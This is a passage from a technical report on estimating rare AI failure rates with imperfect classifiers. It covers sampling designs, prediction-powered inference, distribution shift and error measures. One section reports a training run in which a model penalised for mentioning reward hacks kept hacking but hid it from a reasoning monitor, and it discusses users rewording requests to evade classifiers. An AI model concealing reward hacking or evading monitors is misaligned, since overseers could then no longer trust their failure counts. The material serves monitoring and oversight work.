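The binomial model treats consistent answers as accurate. Its 95% intervals for the false-positive rate missed the value computed from human labels in all 42 combinations of model, prompt and question set. Its intervals for prevalence contained the true value in only 24 of the 42.

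Zhang and Martinez replace each binomial distribution with a beta-binomial, which lets the chance of a "failure" verdict vary between outputs with the same true label. This adds one unknown, ρ, and raises the minimum number of verdicts to five. Coverage for prevalence rose to 38 of 42 because the intervals were much wider. Intervals for the false-positive rate averaged 53 percentage points on the easier questions. Even for the judges that separated right from wrong answers best, the estimated prevalence was off by 2.7 percentage points on average, which is 27 times the failure rate in the running example.

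The lowest prevalence in their data was 24%. Correlated mistakes would distort the estimate more when failures are rare. If the classifier in the running example were a judge that always repeated its first verdict on a case, the 4,995 non-failures it wrongly flags would get the same ten "failure" verdicts as the 900 failures it catches. The binomial model could not tell the two groups apart, so it would estimate the failure rate at 0.59%, the same rate the raw count gives.

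## Using a labelled random sample from deployment

The corrections based on t and f assume that the classifier makes errors at the same rates in deployment as on the validation set. A developer who can get labels for a random sample of deployed outputs doesn't need that assumption, because the share of failures in the sample is an unbiased estimate of the prevalence whatever errors the classifier makes. Using the classifier as well can reduce the number of labels needed.

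Without that help, the number is large. With n labels, the estimate has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. For a relative standard error of r, this must equal (rp)², which gives

n = (1 − p) / (r²p)

In the running example, the developer would need to label 99,900 randomly sampled outputs, about 100 of them failures, to get a relative standard error of 10%. Labelling only flagged outputs takes far fewer labels, but the developer must then know the classifier's recall.

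### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference uses the flags to adjust the result of a random sample. Let ȳ be the share of failures in the labelled sample, q_L the share of that sample that the classifier flags, and q the flag rate over all deployed outputs. The estimate is

p̂ = ȳ + λ(q − q_L)

The original version of the method sets λ to 1. A later version, often called PPI++, chooses the λ that minimises the variance.

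Suppose a random sample of 10,000 outputs contains 12 failures and 70 flagged outputs. At the deployment flag rate of 0.59%, about 59 outputs should be flagged, so the sample has 11 extra flags. About 15% of flags are failures, so the sample probably has about 1.7 extra failures. The tuned version, with λ at about 0.15, subtracts these from the 12 failures, which leaves 10.3, or 1,030 per million. The original version subtracts all 11 and gives about 100 per million.

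Either version is right on average, but the original is much noisier when most flags are false. The table gives the labels needed for a relative standard error of 10%, treating the flag rate as known:

| Estimator | Randomly chosen labels needed |
|---|---|
| Adjusted count, with t and f from the random sample | 632,000 |
| Prediction-powered inference, λ = 1 | 507,000 |
| Labelled sample alone | 99,900 |
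| Prediction-powered inference, best λ | 86,300 |

The order of the three methods that use flags agrees with what Chen and colleagues proved. They show that the original version outperforms the adjusted count and that the tuned version has the smallest variance possible with these data. Maximum likelihood, fitted jointly to the labels and the flags, matches the tuned version in large samples. On Chatbot Arena, the adjusted count's intervals covered most of the possible range, while the original version's were 0.35 to 0.44 wide and the tuned version's were 0.27 to 0.30 wide.

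Their comparison doesn't include using the labelled sample alone, which beats two of the three methods in the running example. This omission matters less at the prevalences they simulated, 10% to 90%. With the example classifier, the original version beats using the labelled sample alone only when the prevalence is above about 0.55%.

The tuned version is never worse than the labels alone in large samples, but here it saves only 14%. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, show that it reduces the number of labels by a share ρ², where ρ is the correlation between flags and true labels. They also point out that this is a limit for every method that is unbiased in large samples and uses the same data. For a classifier that only flags or does not flag,

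ρ² = p²(t − q)² / [p(1 − p) q(1 − q)]

When failures and flags are both rare, the saving is close to pt²/q. Since pt/q is the precision, this is roughly recall times precision, which is 0.90 × 0.153, or 14%. Raising recall to 100% would increase the saving to only 17%, because most flags would still be false. The strict threshold (t = 0.50, f = 0.0001) saves 42%, because five in six of its flags are correct.

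A method can go below this limit if it accepts some bias. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* proposes maximum likelihood estimation with t and f restricted to ranges that are plausible given the labelled data. This reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9%, and by up to about 30% in a version that groups outputs by the judge's confidence. Even with the larger reduction, a developer would need tens of thousands of labels at a prevalence of 0.1%.

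### Sampling flagged and unflagged outputs separately

The limit applies when the developer chooses outputs to label at random. Of 86,300 randomly chosen outputs, only about 500 would be flagged, although flagged outputs include 90% of the failures. The developer can use the classifier before labelling instead, by drawing one random sample from the flagged outputs and another from the unflagged ones. If a is the share of failures in the first sample and b the share in the second, the estimate is

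p̂ = qa + (1 − q)b

Neither t nor f appears in the formula, so it remains valid if they have changed since validation. With n_a and n_b labels in the two groups, the variance is

q² a(1 − a)/n_a + (1 − q)² b(1 − b)/n_b

For a fixed total number of labels, the variance of the estimated failure rate is smallest when the number of labels in each group is proportional to the group's share of outputs multiplied by the standard deviation of its labels. Statisticians call this split Neyman allocation.

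| | Flagged | Unflagged |
|---|---|---|
| Share of deployed outputs | 0.59% | 99.41% |
| Share that are failures | 15.3% | 0.01% |
| Standard deviation of the labels | 0.360 | 0.0100 |
| Share × standard deviation | 0.00212 | 0.00997 |
| Labels for a 10% relative standard error | 2,560 | 12,050 |
| Failures expected among those labels | 391 | 1.2 |

The total number of labels needed is the square of the ratio between the sum of the two products and the target standard error. This is (0.01209 / 0.0001)², or about 14,600, roughly a seventh of what a simple random sample needs. With 2,500 labels, the size of the running example's validation set, this design would have a standard error of about 240 failures per million, compared with 1,763 for the adjusted count.

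The best split depends on failure rates that the developer does not know in advance. For this reason, Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, a paper from Amazon, call it "generally infeasible in practice" and give each group labels in proportion to its size. Here, that would assign only 86 of the 14,600 labels to flagged outputs, and the relative standard error would be 24%. A rough guess at the best split would cut that error by about half. An equal split would give 12%, and a split based on a tenfold underestimate of the failure rate among unflagged outputs would give 11%.

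A looser threshold makes this design more efficient but makes tuned prediction-powered inference less so:

| Threshold | Labels for prediction-powered inference, best λ | Labels for separate sampling, best split |
|---|---|---|
| MAX (t = 97.7%, f = 2.63%) | 96,500 | 9,600 |
| Original (t = 90%, f = 0.5%) | 86,300 | 14,600 |
| Strict (t = 50%, f = 0.01%) | 58,300 | 51,000 |

False flags add little work when the developer will label a sample of the flags anyway, but missed failures add a lot because the developer has to look for them among nearly a million other outputs.

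Rafe and Das (2026), in *Counting the Uncounted*, used this kind of design at a similar prevalence to estimate how many of 5,018,079 Texas police reports of car crashes mention a pregnant person. A search for words such as "unborn" flagged 6,840 reports (0.14%), and a language model checked all of them and confirmed 5,333. The model also checked 499,306 of the unflagged reports, about one in ten, to estimate how many the search had missed. The estimated total was 5,467, with a 95% interval from 5,306 to 5,577.

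They applied the Rogan–Gladen correction for the model's errors only to the flagged reports. About 78% of those reports were positive, so a small error in the false-positive rate had little effect, whereas over all five million reports it could have made the estimate unreliable. Among the unflagged reports, people checked only those that the model had rated as positive or borderline, so the count would leave out any pregnancy that both the word search and the model missed.

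### Weighting the sample by score

A developer whose classifier gives graded scores can vary the chance of selection continuously instead of using two groups. Each failure found then counts in inverse proportion to its chance of selection, which keeps the estimate unbiased. If s is an output's true probability of failure and the developer samples in proportion to some function g of the score, the variance is approximately

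[ average(g) × average(s/g) − p² ] / n

Making g constant gives simple random sampling. Setting g equal to s, a perfectly calibrated probability, gives exactly the same variance. It finds many more failures, but the few among low-scoring outputs have such large weights that they cancel the benefit. The variance is lowest when g is the square root of s.

Under the normal score distributions used earlier, square-root weighting would need about 2,400 labels for a relative standard error of 10%. Weighting by uncorrected half-and-half probabilities would need about 7,500, because they exaggerate small probabilities and so make low-scoring outputs more likely to be selected. The right exponent therefore depends on the scale of the scores.

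Marsigli and Lopez de Haro tested such designs on the errors of deployed classifiers. In one private dataset, the classifier was wrong on 0.44% of the 342,035 items. With 500 labels, dividing the items into groups cut the mean squared error by a factor of 2.6 compared with random sampling. Weighting by the square root of a score cut it by a factor of 4.2, and combining the two methods cut it by a factor of 6.3. With 2,500 labels, weighting alone did slightly better than the combination. On a small breast-cancer dataset, weighting did slightly worse than random sampling because the scores predicted the errors poorly.

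### Pinterest's daily measurement

Pinterest has run a score-weighted system every day for more than a year, as Dobi and colleagues describe. Because Pinterest counts views, not posts, the system gives every post a daily sampling weight that depends on its views as well as its score:

views^ν × (score^γ + ε)

where the score comes from an existing safety model. In production, ν and γ are both 1. The small constant ε gives every post some chance of selection, and posts without a score get a stand-in such as the day's median.

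The system draws about 10,000 to 100,000 posts a day for each policy area, with probabilities proportional to these weights. It then divides each post's views by the post's probability of selection, and the estimate is the share of the reweighted total that comes from violating posts. When ν is 1, the views cancel, and each label counts in proportion to 1/(score + ε). A violation with a score of 0.01 therefore counts about 90 times as much as one with a score of 0.9.

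The safety score affects only how likely the system is to sample each post. A separate language model labels the sampled posts, using the written policy and a prompt that specialists have reviewed. Before a new measurement goes live, Pinterest compares the model's labels with the majority vote of three human reviewers, and afterwards people check a random part of each day's sample. Labelling this way costs about 95% less than human review.

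Weighting by score made violations 6 to 11 times as common in the sample in three policy areas. The gain in precision is harder to judge because Pinterest does not disclose its actual rates. In a simulation with a violation rate of 0.5% and 10,000 labels, weighting by score raised the share of violations in the sample from 0.5% to 1.9% and made the interval 46% narrower. Without weighting, an interval that narrow would take more than three times as many labels.

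To detect overly uneven weights, Pinterest tracks the effective sample size,

(Σaᵢ)² / Σaᵢ²

where aᵢ is the reweighted number of views for post i. This is roughly the number of equally weighted labels that would be as informative. In the simulation, raising γ to 4 made 20% of the sample violations, but the effective sample size fell to about 1% of the labels and the interval was 2.9 times as wide as with γ at 1. It is an imperfect guide, though. With γ at 2 it was only 8% of the labels, yet the interval was narrower than with γ at 1. When Dobi and colleagues made the safety scores much less accurate, the interval widened by 63% but the effective sample size hardly changed. Pinterest therefore also tracks the number of violations in each sample.

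Reweighting corrects for which posts the system draws but not for wrong labels, so a false-positive rate of 0.1% would still nearly double the estimate when the true rate is 0.1%. Pinterest's one-tenth rule for switching to the adjusted count therefore applies here too. The team also switches when the labelling model's disagreement with human labels approaches the smallest change it wants to detect. Just below the one-tenth limit, false positives inflate the estimate by at most 11%, which a recall of 90% would almost exactly offset. But at a true rate of 0.1%, the limit corresponds to a false-positive rate of about 0.01%, and confirming a rate that low takes tens of thousands of labelled non-violations.

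It is cheaper to collect labels only occasionally. Sadinle, Bouyarmane and colleagues propose this for Amazon's product listings in *Semi-Automated Estimation of Weighted Rates for E-commerce Catalog Quality Monitoring*. Auditors measure a classifier's t and f at the start of a cycle, and the adjusted count then gives later estimates without new labels. The method assumes that t and f stay the same over time and, in its simple form, that they are the same for popular and unpopular products. Pinterest doesn't need the first assumption for its safety model because it samples daily, and it avoids the second for its labelling model by checking that model on the same weighted sample.

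### The failures that the classifier misses

Whatever the design, the developer must still estimate how many failures the classifier misses. In the running example with 14,600 labels, the unflagged sample contains 1.2 failures on average, and each one stands for about 82 in deployment:

| Failures found among 12,050 unflagged labels | Chance | Typical estimate (failures per million) |
|---|---|---|
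| 0 | 30% | 900 |
| 1 | 36% | 980 |
| 2 | 22% | 1,065 |
| 3 or more | 12% | 1,150 or more |

When the sample contains no missed failures, the usual formula treats their number as exactly zero. The standard error is then only about 42, and most of the intervals exclude the true rate. Over many samples, the nominal 95% interval would contain the true rate only about 80% of the time. The rule of three is safer for the unflagged group because it allows for up to about 250 missed failures when the sample contains none.

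With fewer labels, finding a single failure changes the estimate more. If the developer had only 2,500 labels and used the best split, four samples in five would contain no unflagged failure, and finding one would add about 480 to the estimate.

Score-weighted samples can be even more fragile. Suppose the classifier gives 100 of the 1,000 failures a one-in-a-million probability of being failures. With square-root weighting and 2,400 labels, about 95% of samples would miss all 100 and give an estimate near 900. Each one that did appear in a sample would add about 2,100 to the estimate. Choosing half of the sample uniformly at random would reduce that amount to about 830, but more than 85% of samples would still contain none of these failures.

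Wu, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Pro-Active Inference*, found this kind of problem in data on 142,404 card payments, of which 223 (0.16%) were fraudulent. Their classifier gave 39 of the frauds a less than 1% probability of being fraudulent. They compared three sampling methods that favour payments the classifier is uncertain about, each with half of the selection probability spread evenly across all payments. With about 3,560 labels, the methods' 95% intervals contained the true rate 63%, 65% and 82% of the time. Intervals from random sampling contained it 92% of the time, with or without prediction-powered inference.

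Wu and colleagues suspect that the frauds with low scores are part of the cause. Finding one raises both the estimate and its standard error, so a sample that misses them all gives an estimate that is too low and an interval that is too narrow. They left this dataset out of their comparison of precision because a narrow interval isn't useful if it misses the true rate. On two of the other seven datasets, their method was less precise than random sampling.

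Pinterest's system flags days on which a few heavily weighted violations dominate the estimate. If the rate rises enough to trigger an alert, the system labels the same posts again and experts check the most influential violations. The experts can remove a false positive with a large weight, but they cannot find violations that the labelling model missed, because they check only posts it labelled as violations.

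Labelling more outputs improves the estimate only slowly. To find ten of the failures that the classifier misses in the running example, the developer would have to label about 99,000 unflagged outputs, almost as many as the simple random sample required.

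## When failures change their appearance or evade the classifier

A developer who cannot afford a large random sample has to rely on a true-positive rate t and a false-positive rate f measured in the past. Either may have changed since then. If t′ and f′ are their present values in deployment, the flag rate is now t′p + f′(1 − p), but the developer still subtracts the old f and divides by the old t − f. The error in the estimate is therefore

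p̂ − p = [ (t′ − t)p + (f′ − f)(1 − p) ] / (t − f)

Suppose that recall in the running example falls from 90% to 45%. The classifier flags 5,445 outputs instead of 5,895, and the estimate drops to 497 failures per million, although the true rate is still 1,000. In the earlier case, where recall was unchanged and the false-positive rate rose from 0.5% to 0.6%, the estimate rose to 2,116.

The formula multiplies a change in t by p and a change in f by 1 − p. Halving the recall therefore halves the estimate at any prevalence, while the rise in f adds about 0.1 percentage points to it:

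| True prevalence | Estimate if t falls to 45% | Estimate if f rises to 0.6% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.97% | 10.10% |
| 1% | 0.50% | 1.11% |
| 0.1% | 0.050% | 0.21% |
| 0.01% | 0.005% | 0.12% |

At a prevalence of 0.1%, a change of one percentage point in f affects the estimate 999 times as much as the same change in t. A small fall in f distorts the estimate as much as a small rise. If f fell to 0.41%, the estimate would be zero. The confidence interval doesn't reveal the problem in any of these cases, because the developer computes it from the old error rates.

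### When ordinary traffic changes

The false-positive rate f can rise even if the classifier treats every output as before, because users may start asking about different things. Suppose that 1% of outputs concern a risky subject, that 5% of these are failures, making up half of all failures, and that the classifier wrongly flags 10% of the harmless outputs on this subject. If the subject's share of traffic doubles to 2%, the true number of failures rises to about 1,500 per million. But f rises from 0.5% to 0.59%, and the adjusted count, which still uses the old f, gives about 2,500.

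This is covariate shift, because each kind of input is as likely to be a failure as before. In principle, the developer can easily handle it by averaging the correct failure probabilities over the new traffic. Here that means adding 2% × 5% to the contribution from other subjects, which gives the right answer of about 1,500.

The same approach generally fails with flags, where it means measuring what share of flagged and unflagged outputs were failures in the original data and applying those shares to the new flag rate. Tasche shows this in the *Proceedings of the 2nd International Workshop on Learning to Quantify*, edited by del Coz, González and colleagues (2022). In his example, a single measurement is normally distributed in both classes, with means of 0 and 1.5 and a standard deviation of 1, and 30% of the original items are positive. The new items have a higher average measurement,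 2.5, but an item with any given measurement is as likely to be positive as before.

The true prevalence among the new items is about 76%. Applying the old shares to the new flag rate gives at most about 65%, whatever threshold the developer chooses. This is too low because the flagged items now lie further above the threshold, so a larger share of them are positive. The ordinary adjusted count is even less accurate, giving 138% at a threshold of 1.

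Tasche proves that a simpler summary can safely replace the full input for every change in the mix of existing inputs only if it predicts the class as well as the full input does, which a flag almost never does. Under label shift, the summary doesn't have to meet this condition, so the adjusted count can work with flags alone.

Under covariate shift, the developer therefore needs well-estimated probabilities of failure based on the full input, or on a summary that loses nothing relevant. For rare failures, this again means checking very small probabilities, which is difficult. The probabilities must also come from data in which each kind of input fails as often as it does in deployment, and a validation set enriched by label does not meet this condition. Tasche suggests instead averaging the counts from many classifiers trained with different penalties for misses and false alarms, but notes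 that nobody has tested this approach thoroughly.

### A falling failure rate or growing evasion

Recall is more likely to fall when users want the failures. Suppose half the failures come from people who seek harmful output and reword their requests until the classifier misses all their failures. If the classifier still catches 90% of the other half, its overall recall is 45%.

The developer sees the flags fall from 5,895 to 5,445, far more than chance would explain, and could take this as evidence that a recent fix worked. But the flag-rate equation has three unknowns, and the flag rate supplies only one number. Even if f is still exactly 0.5%, the same 5,445 flags are consistent with any of these:

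| Recall in deployment | Failures per million |
|---|---|
| 90% | 497 |
| 45% | 1,000 |
| 25% | 1,816 |
| 10% | 4,684 |

Evasion can also hide an increase in failures. If failures doubled to 2,000 while recall halved, the classifier would flag 5,890 outputs, five fewer than before, and the developer would report no change.

A developer who labels a sample of the flags no longer needs to know f, but still needs to know recall. In the evasion example, precision falls from 15.3% to 8.3%, and the developer learns that the classifier now catches 450 failures instead of 900, but not how many it misses.

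### Training against the classifier

A developer can cause the same problem by training a model to avoid the classifier's flags. Suppose the training removes 80% of the failures that the classifier would have caught and none of those it would have missed. Of the original 1,000 failures, 180 detectable and 100 undetectable ones remain. Recall has fallen to 64%, and the adjusted count gives about 200 failures instead of 280. If training removed every detectable failure, the adjusted count would be zero even though 100 failures remained. The count is too low in this example because the training removed only failures the classifier could detect, not because the model learned to disguise its failures.

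Training may also teach a model to hide failures. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing the task as intended. The run was small and did not contribute to any production model. Figures for the run come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

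During training, hacking-related terms in the reasoning became 61% less frequent, while solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning, mentions of hacks stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

A monitor that detected every hack the model mentioned and no others would have had a recall of 88.8% at the start and 63.6% at the end. If the number of hacks rose by 26%, as the solution features suggest, the number of mentioned hacks would have fallen by about 10%. A developer who corrected the monitor's count with its original recall would have reported that hacks had fallen by about 10%.

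The terms became much rarer than this calculation predicts. The model may have used fewer of them when it mentioned a hack, or in tasks where it did not hack. Counting suspicious terms would have been even more misleading than counting mentioned hacks.

### Error rates that differ between models

Replacing a model can change both t and f, because the new model words its failures and its ordinary answers differently. Fiedler measured this effect on MMLU-Pro questions, using two models of similar accuracy, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, received each question and the model's reasoning with the final answer removed, and assessed whether the reasoning led to the correct answer.

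Fiedler measured the judges' error rates on a third of the questions and tested the corrections on the rest. To imitate a developer who has labels only for an existing model, Fiedler applied the rates measured on Qwen's answers to both models.

If wrong answers count as failures, Mistral Large had a false-positive rate of 1.2% on Qwen's biology answers and 25.4% on Gemma 3's. Its recall differed much less, at 39.5% for Qwen and 34.8% for Gemma 3. Gemma 3 was actually wrong on 23.4% of the test questions, but correcting its count with the classifier's error rates on Qwen gave an estimate of 75.6%. The error formula accounts for about 46 of the 52 excess percentage points, nearly all due to the difference in the false-positive rate f. Fiedler derives an equivalent formula and uses it to explain most of a smaller error on the maths questions.

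The error carried over to the comparison between the models. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen in biology, but with Mistral Large as the judge the methods gave these results:

| Method | Gemma 3's estimated lead (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judgements | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Adjusted count, Qwen's error rates for both | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
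| Adjusted count, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference, separate labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

With Gemma 4 31B as the judge, reusing Qwen's error rates also reversed the result, giving −21.8 points. Using separate error rates avoided a confidently wrong result but made the interval too wide to be useful. Prediction-powered inference got the direction right but overstated the lead. Fiedler proves that prediction-powered inference can reuse another model's labels without bias only if λ is 1/(t − f), which makes the method identical to the adjusted count.

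Fiedler recommends measuring t − f separately for each model and checking whether the difference is close to zero, but warns that this check is not enough. On the maths questions, the 95% interval for the difference under Mistral Large included zero. The two models' true accuracies were within 0.3 points of each other, but the shared correction put Gemma 3 behind by 8.9 points (interval 3.0 to 15.6).

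For rare failures, the check would have to be far more precise. A difference of 0.1 percentage points between two models' false-positive rates is enough to double the estimate in the running example. Measuring that difference with a standard error of 0.01 percentage points would take about a million labelled non-failures from each model.

### Checking for a change in recall

One quick check is to fit a mixture of the validation scores for failures and non-failures to the scores from deployment. If no prevalence p gives a good fit, something other than the prevalence has changed.

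This check can detect partial evasion. Suppose every failure's score falls by the same amount until recall is 45%. Under the normal score distributions used earlier, the adjusted count is 497 failures at the original threshold but only about 160 at the strict one (t = 0.50, f = 0.0001). If the developer knew f exactly at both thresholds, the two estimates would differ by about four standard errors. With only 2,000 labelled non-failures, the uncertainty in f would hide this difference.

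The check can't detect more successful evasion. If half of the failures have the same distribution of scores as non-failures, the deployed scores are distributed exactly as they would be under label shift with half as many failures. The mixture then fits perfectly at about 500 failures per million instead of the true 1,000, and no amount of unlabelled data can reveal the error.

A developer can measure recall directly by running the classifier on recent labelled failures, and a few are enough to detect a large drop. Among 20 such failures, a classifier with 90% recall would flag about 18, and one with 45% recall about nine. But the developer must find the failures without using the classifier, because measured recall will be 100% if they all come from flagged outputs. Finding 20 in a random sample would require labelling about 20,000 outputs. Collecting failures from user complaints takes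 less labelling, though people who wanted the harmful output are unlikely to complain.

A second detector can find failures that the first one misses. Suppose reviewers check both detectors' flags and confirm that the first caught 450 failures, the second caught 600, and both caught 270 of the same ones. The first detector therefore caught 45% of the failures that the second caught. If the two detectors miss failures independently, the first also caught 45% of all failures, so the total is 450/0.45, or 1,000. Ecologists estimate animal populations the same way, from the share of marked animals they catch again.

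The calculation underestimates the total if the same rewording hides failures from both detectors. Suppose there are 1,000 failures, and neither detector catches the 500 evasive ones. Of the other 500, the first detector catches 90% and the second 60%. They catch 450 and 300, with 270 in common, so the estimated total is 500, half the true number. The detectors need to use different evidence, such as the solution features and the written reasoning in Google's example.

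Two detectors can also help track changes over time. Their corrected counts may disagree because each has its own error in f. But if f is stable, that error is the same every week and cancels when the developer compares one week with the next. In the evasion example, the first detector's flags fall by 450, about four times the standard error of such a difference. If a second detector with similar error rates shows no fall, evasion of the first becomes more plausible than a real improvement.

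### Ranges for t and f

A developer who does not trust any single value of t or f can assume a range for each and work out which prevalences are possible. The adjusted count falls as either error rate rises, as long as the flag rate lies between f and t. The lowest possible prevalence therefore comes from the highest values of t and f, and the highest prevalence from the lowest values. With the original 5,895 flags, the ranges are:

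| Assumed t | Assumed f | Possible failures per million |
|---|---|---|
| 45% to 95% | exactly 0.5% | 950 to 2,010 |
| 45% to 95% | 0.49% to 0.51% | 840 to 2,240 |
| 45% to 95% | 0.4% to 0.6% | 0 to 4,250 |
| unknown | exactly 0.5% | 900 to 1,000,000 |

In the last row, the developer can still say there are at least 900 failures, because recall cannot exceed 100%. There is no useful upper limit, because the classifier could be missing any number of failures.

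*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* restricts maximum likelihood to plausible ranges of t and f. Each range is the middle 75% of the posterior distribution under a uniform prior. For the running example's validation set, the ranges are about 88–91% for t and 0.37–0.74% for f, which allow anything from zero to about 2,530 failures per million.

The paper analyses the effect of wrong limits in the simplified case where the developer fixes t and f at single values. As the data grow, the estimate's variance disappears but the bias from the wrong values remains. An error in f causes (1 − p)/p times as much bias as an equal error in t, which is the same factor of 999 as in the error formula when p = 0.001. The researchers therefore stress the need for accurate limits on f when failures are rare.

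Their labelled examples come from the same model as the unlabelled outputs, so the ranges account for sampling error but not for later changes. They leave the transfer of error rates between tasks to future work. In the evasion example, the true recall of 45% is far below the 88–91% range, and labelling more of the old failures would only narrow that range.

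## Testing and comparing estimators at low prevalence

A developer choosing among these methods can consult published comparisons, in which researchers run each method on labelled test samples and average its errors. The method that performs best depends on how the researchers measure error and which prevalences they test.

### Error measures

The simplest measure is absolute error, the average gap between the estimated and true share of each class:

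AE = (1/n) Σ |p̂(y) − p(y)|

where n is the number of classes and the sum runs over every class y. With only failures and non-failures, both gaps are the same size, so AE is |p̂ − p|. In the running example, classify-and-count has an absolute error of 0.0049. A method that ignored the data and always answered zero would have an absolute error of only 0.001. It would even beat the clipped adjusted count, whose average over many validation sets is about 0.0011.

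Relative absolute error divides each gap by the true share:

RAE = (1/n) Σ |p̂(y) − p(y)| / p(y)

Relative absolute error (RAE), like absolute error (AE), favours the method that always estimates zero. Within one test sample, RAE is AE multiplied by a constant, so both measures rank the methods in the same order. Using RAE only changes how much each sample counts in an average over different prevalences.

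Normalised Kullback–Leibler divergence compares the two sets of shares through their logarithms:

KLD = Σ p(y) log[p(y) / p̂(y)]

NKLD = 2e^KLD / (e^KLD + 1) − 1

KLD grows without limit as the estimated share of a class that is present approaches zero. NKLD, which compresses KLD to a range from 0 to 1, therefore penalises an estimate of zero heavily.

RAE is undefined if a class is absent from the sample, and NKLD if a method estimates zero for a class that is present. Researchers avoid this by adding a small constant ε to every true and estimated share and rescaling the shares to sum to 1. Sebastiani (2018), in *Evaluation Measures for Quantification*, uses the common choice of 1/(2m), where m is the number of items in the test sample. For a million outputs, that is 5 × 10⁻⁷. *A Comparative Evaluation of Quantification Methods* uses 10⁻⁸ for NKLD. In the running example, this choice decides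 which method wins:

| Method | AE | RAE | NKLD, ε = 5 × 10⁻⁷ | NKLD, ε = 10⁻⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always zero | 0.0010 | 0.50 | 0.0033 | 0.0053 |
| Classify-and-count | 0.0049 | 2.45 | 0.0016 | 0.0016 |
| Adjusted count, clipped (average) | 0.0011 | 0.54 | 0.0011 | 0.0017 |

The adjusted count gives zero for about 30% of validation sets, and a smaller ε increases the penalty for each of those zeros. With the smaller ε, classify-and-count scores better than the adjusted count, even though its estimate is nearly six times too high.

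### When the smoothing constant takes over

The smoothing constant has an even larger effect on relative error when a test sample contains almost no failures. With ε at 1/(2m), the failures' contribution to the sum in RAE is

|k̂ − k| / (k + ½)

where k is the true number of failures in the sample and k̂ the estimated number. The constant therefore adds half a failure to the denominator. This is trivial when k is 1,000, but when k is zero it is the whole denominator. For classify-and-count on a million outputs, the results are:

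| True failures | Estimated failures | RAE |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 1 | 5,001 | 1,667 |
| 10 | 5,009 | 238 |
| 100 | 5,090 | 25 |
| 1,000 | 5,895 | 2.4 |

The method makes almost the same absolute error in every row. If one in 1,000 test samples contained no failures, that sample would add 5 to the average RAE, which is twice the method's RAE on a sample with 1,000 failures.

Sample size matters just as much. In a sample of 250 outputs with no failures, the same classifier would flag 1.25 outputs on average, giving an RAE of about 1.25 instead of 5,000. Average relative errors from tests with different sample sizes are therefore not comparable if some samples contain no failures.

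### Properties that conflict

Sebastiani asks which properties an error measure should have, and checks nine measures against eight properties. All nine measures have four of them, such as being zero only when the estimate is exactly right. The measures differ on the other four:

- Maximum: the largest possible error is the same in every test sample.
- Impartiality: overestimates and underestimates of the same size count equally.
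- Relativity: an error of a given size counts more for a rarer class.
- Absoluteness: an error of a given size counts the same at every prevalence.

| Measure | Maximum | Impartiality | Relativity | Absoluteness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute error | no | yes | no | yes |
| Relative absolute error | no | yes | yes | no |
| NKLD | yes | no | no | no |
| Discordance ratio | no | no | yes | no |

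An error measure cannot satisfy both relativity and absoluteness, and the right choice depends on the use. In Sebastiani's example of a rare cause of death, estimating that it accounts for 1.01% of deaths when the true figure is 0.01% could suggest an epidemic, while estimating 11% when the true figure is 10% would not. For an airline predicting how many passengers will miss a flight, an error of five percentage points leaves the same number of seats empty whatever the true rate. A developer measuring rare failures is closer to the cause-of-death case.

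None of the nine measures combines a fixed maximum with either relativity or absoluteness. Sebastiani would give up the fixed maximum and use absolute error for cases like the airline's and relative error for cases like the epidemiologist's. In the journal version of *Evaluation Measures for Quantification*, he accepts that results then can't be compared across samples with different true prevalences, but points out that this affects all methods in the same way. With two classes, the largest possible RAE is 1 at a prevalence of 50% and 500 at 0.1%, so a few samples with rare failures can determine a method's average.

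Impartiality is more debatable for rare failures than Sebastiani allows. If there are 1,000 failures, an impartial measure treats an estimate of zero as no worse than an estimate of 2,000. A developer who reads "zero" may do nothing, while one who reads "2,000" knows the approximate scale of the problem. A measure based on ratios, such as the multiplicative error that OpenAI uses, treats 500 and 2,000 as equally wrong instead.

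The discordance ratio in the table also works this way, dividing each gap between the true and estimated shares by the larger of the two. In the running example, it gives the adjusted count an average of 0.31, classify-and-count 0.42 and the constant answer of zero 0.50, which is the most sensible order of any measure here. Sebastiani objects that a method tuned to minimise such a measure will err in the direction that the measure penalises less. He would prefer researchers to state explicitly how serious they consider overestimates and underestimates to be.

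### Artificial and natural prevalence

Researchers also have to choose the test samples. Under the natural-prevalence protocol, they test on data as collected, usually with one test set per dataset. Under the artificial-prevalence protocol, they randomly remove items from one class or another to build many samples, with prevalences spread from 0 to 100%. This creates pure label shift, which most of the methods being tested assume.

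In *Tweet Sentiment Quantification*, Moreo and Sebastiani (2020) defend the artificial protocol. A quantifier makes one estimate per sample, so testing it on 11 datasets with one sample each is like testing a classifier on 11 documents. Natural test sets also tend to have nearly the same class shares as the training data, so a method that always reports the training shares would do well on them and might beat every real quantifier. Critics usually object that the artificial protocol tests prevalences that would rarely occur in practice. Moreo and Sebastiani answer that it is the fairest choice when nobody knows how prevalence will change.

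A developer whose system rarely fails knows that the prevalence of failures is low. If test prevalences are uniform between 0 and 100%, only one sample in a thousand has a prevalence below 0.1%. A method that overestimated the prevalence of every such sample by one percentage point would add only 0.001 percentage points to its average absolute error.

The LeQua 2022 competition shows how little a test with uniformly drawn prevalences covers low prevalence. *LeQua@CLEF2022* (Esuli, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2021) describes its binary task, in which teams estimated the share of positive and negative Amazon product reviews in 5,000 samples of 250 reviews each. The organisers drew the prevalences uniformly, so about five samples would have had a target prevalence below 0.1%. Even those samples could not have tested a rate of 0.1%, because the lowest rate above zero in 250 reviews is 0.4%.

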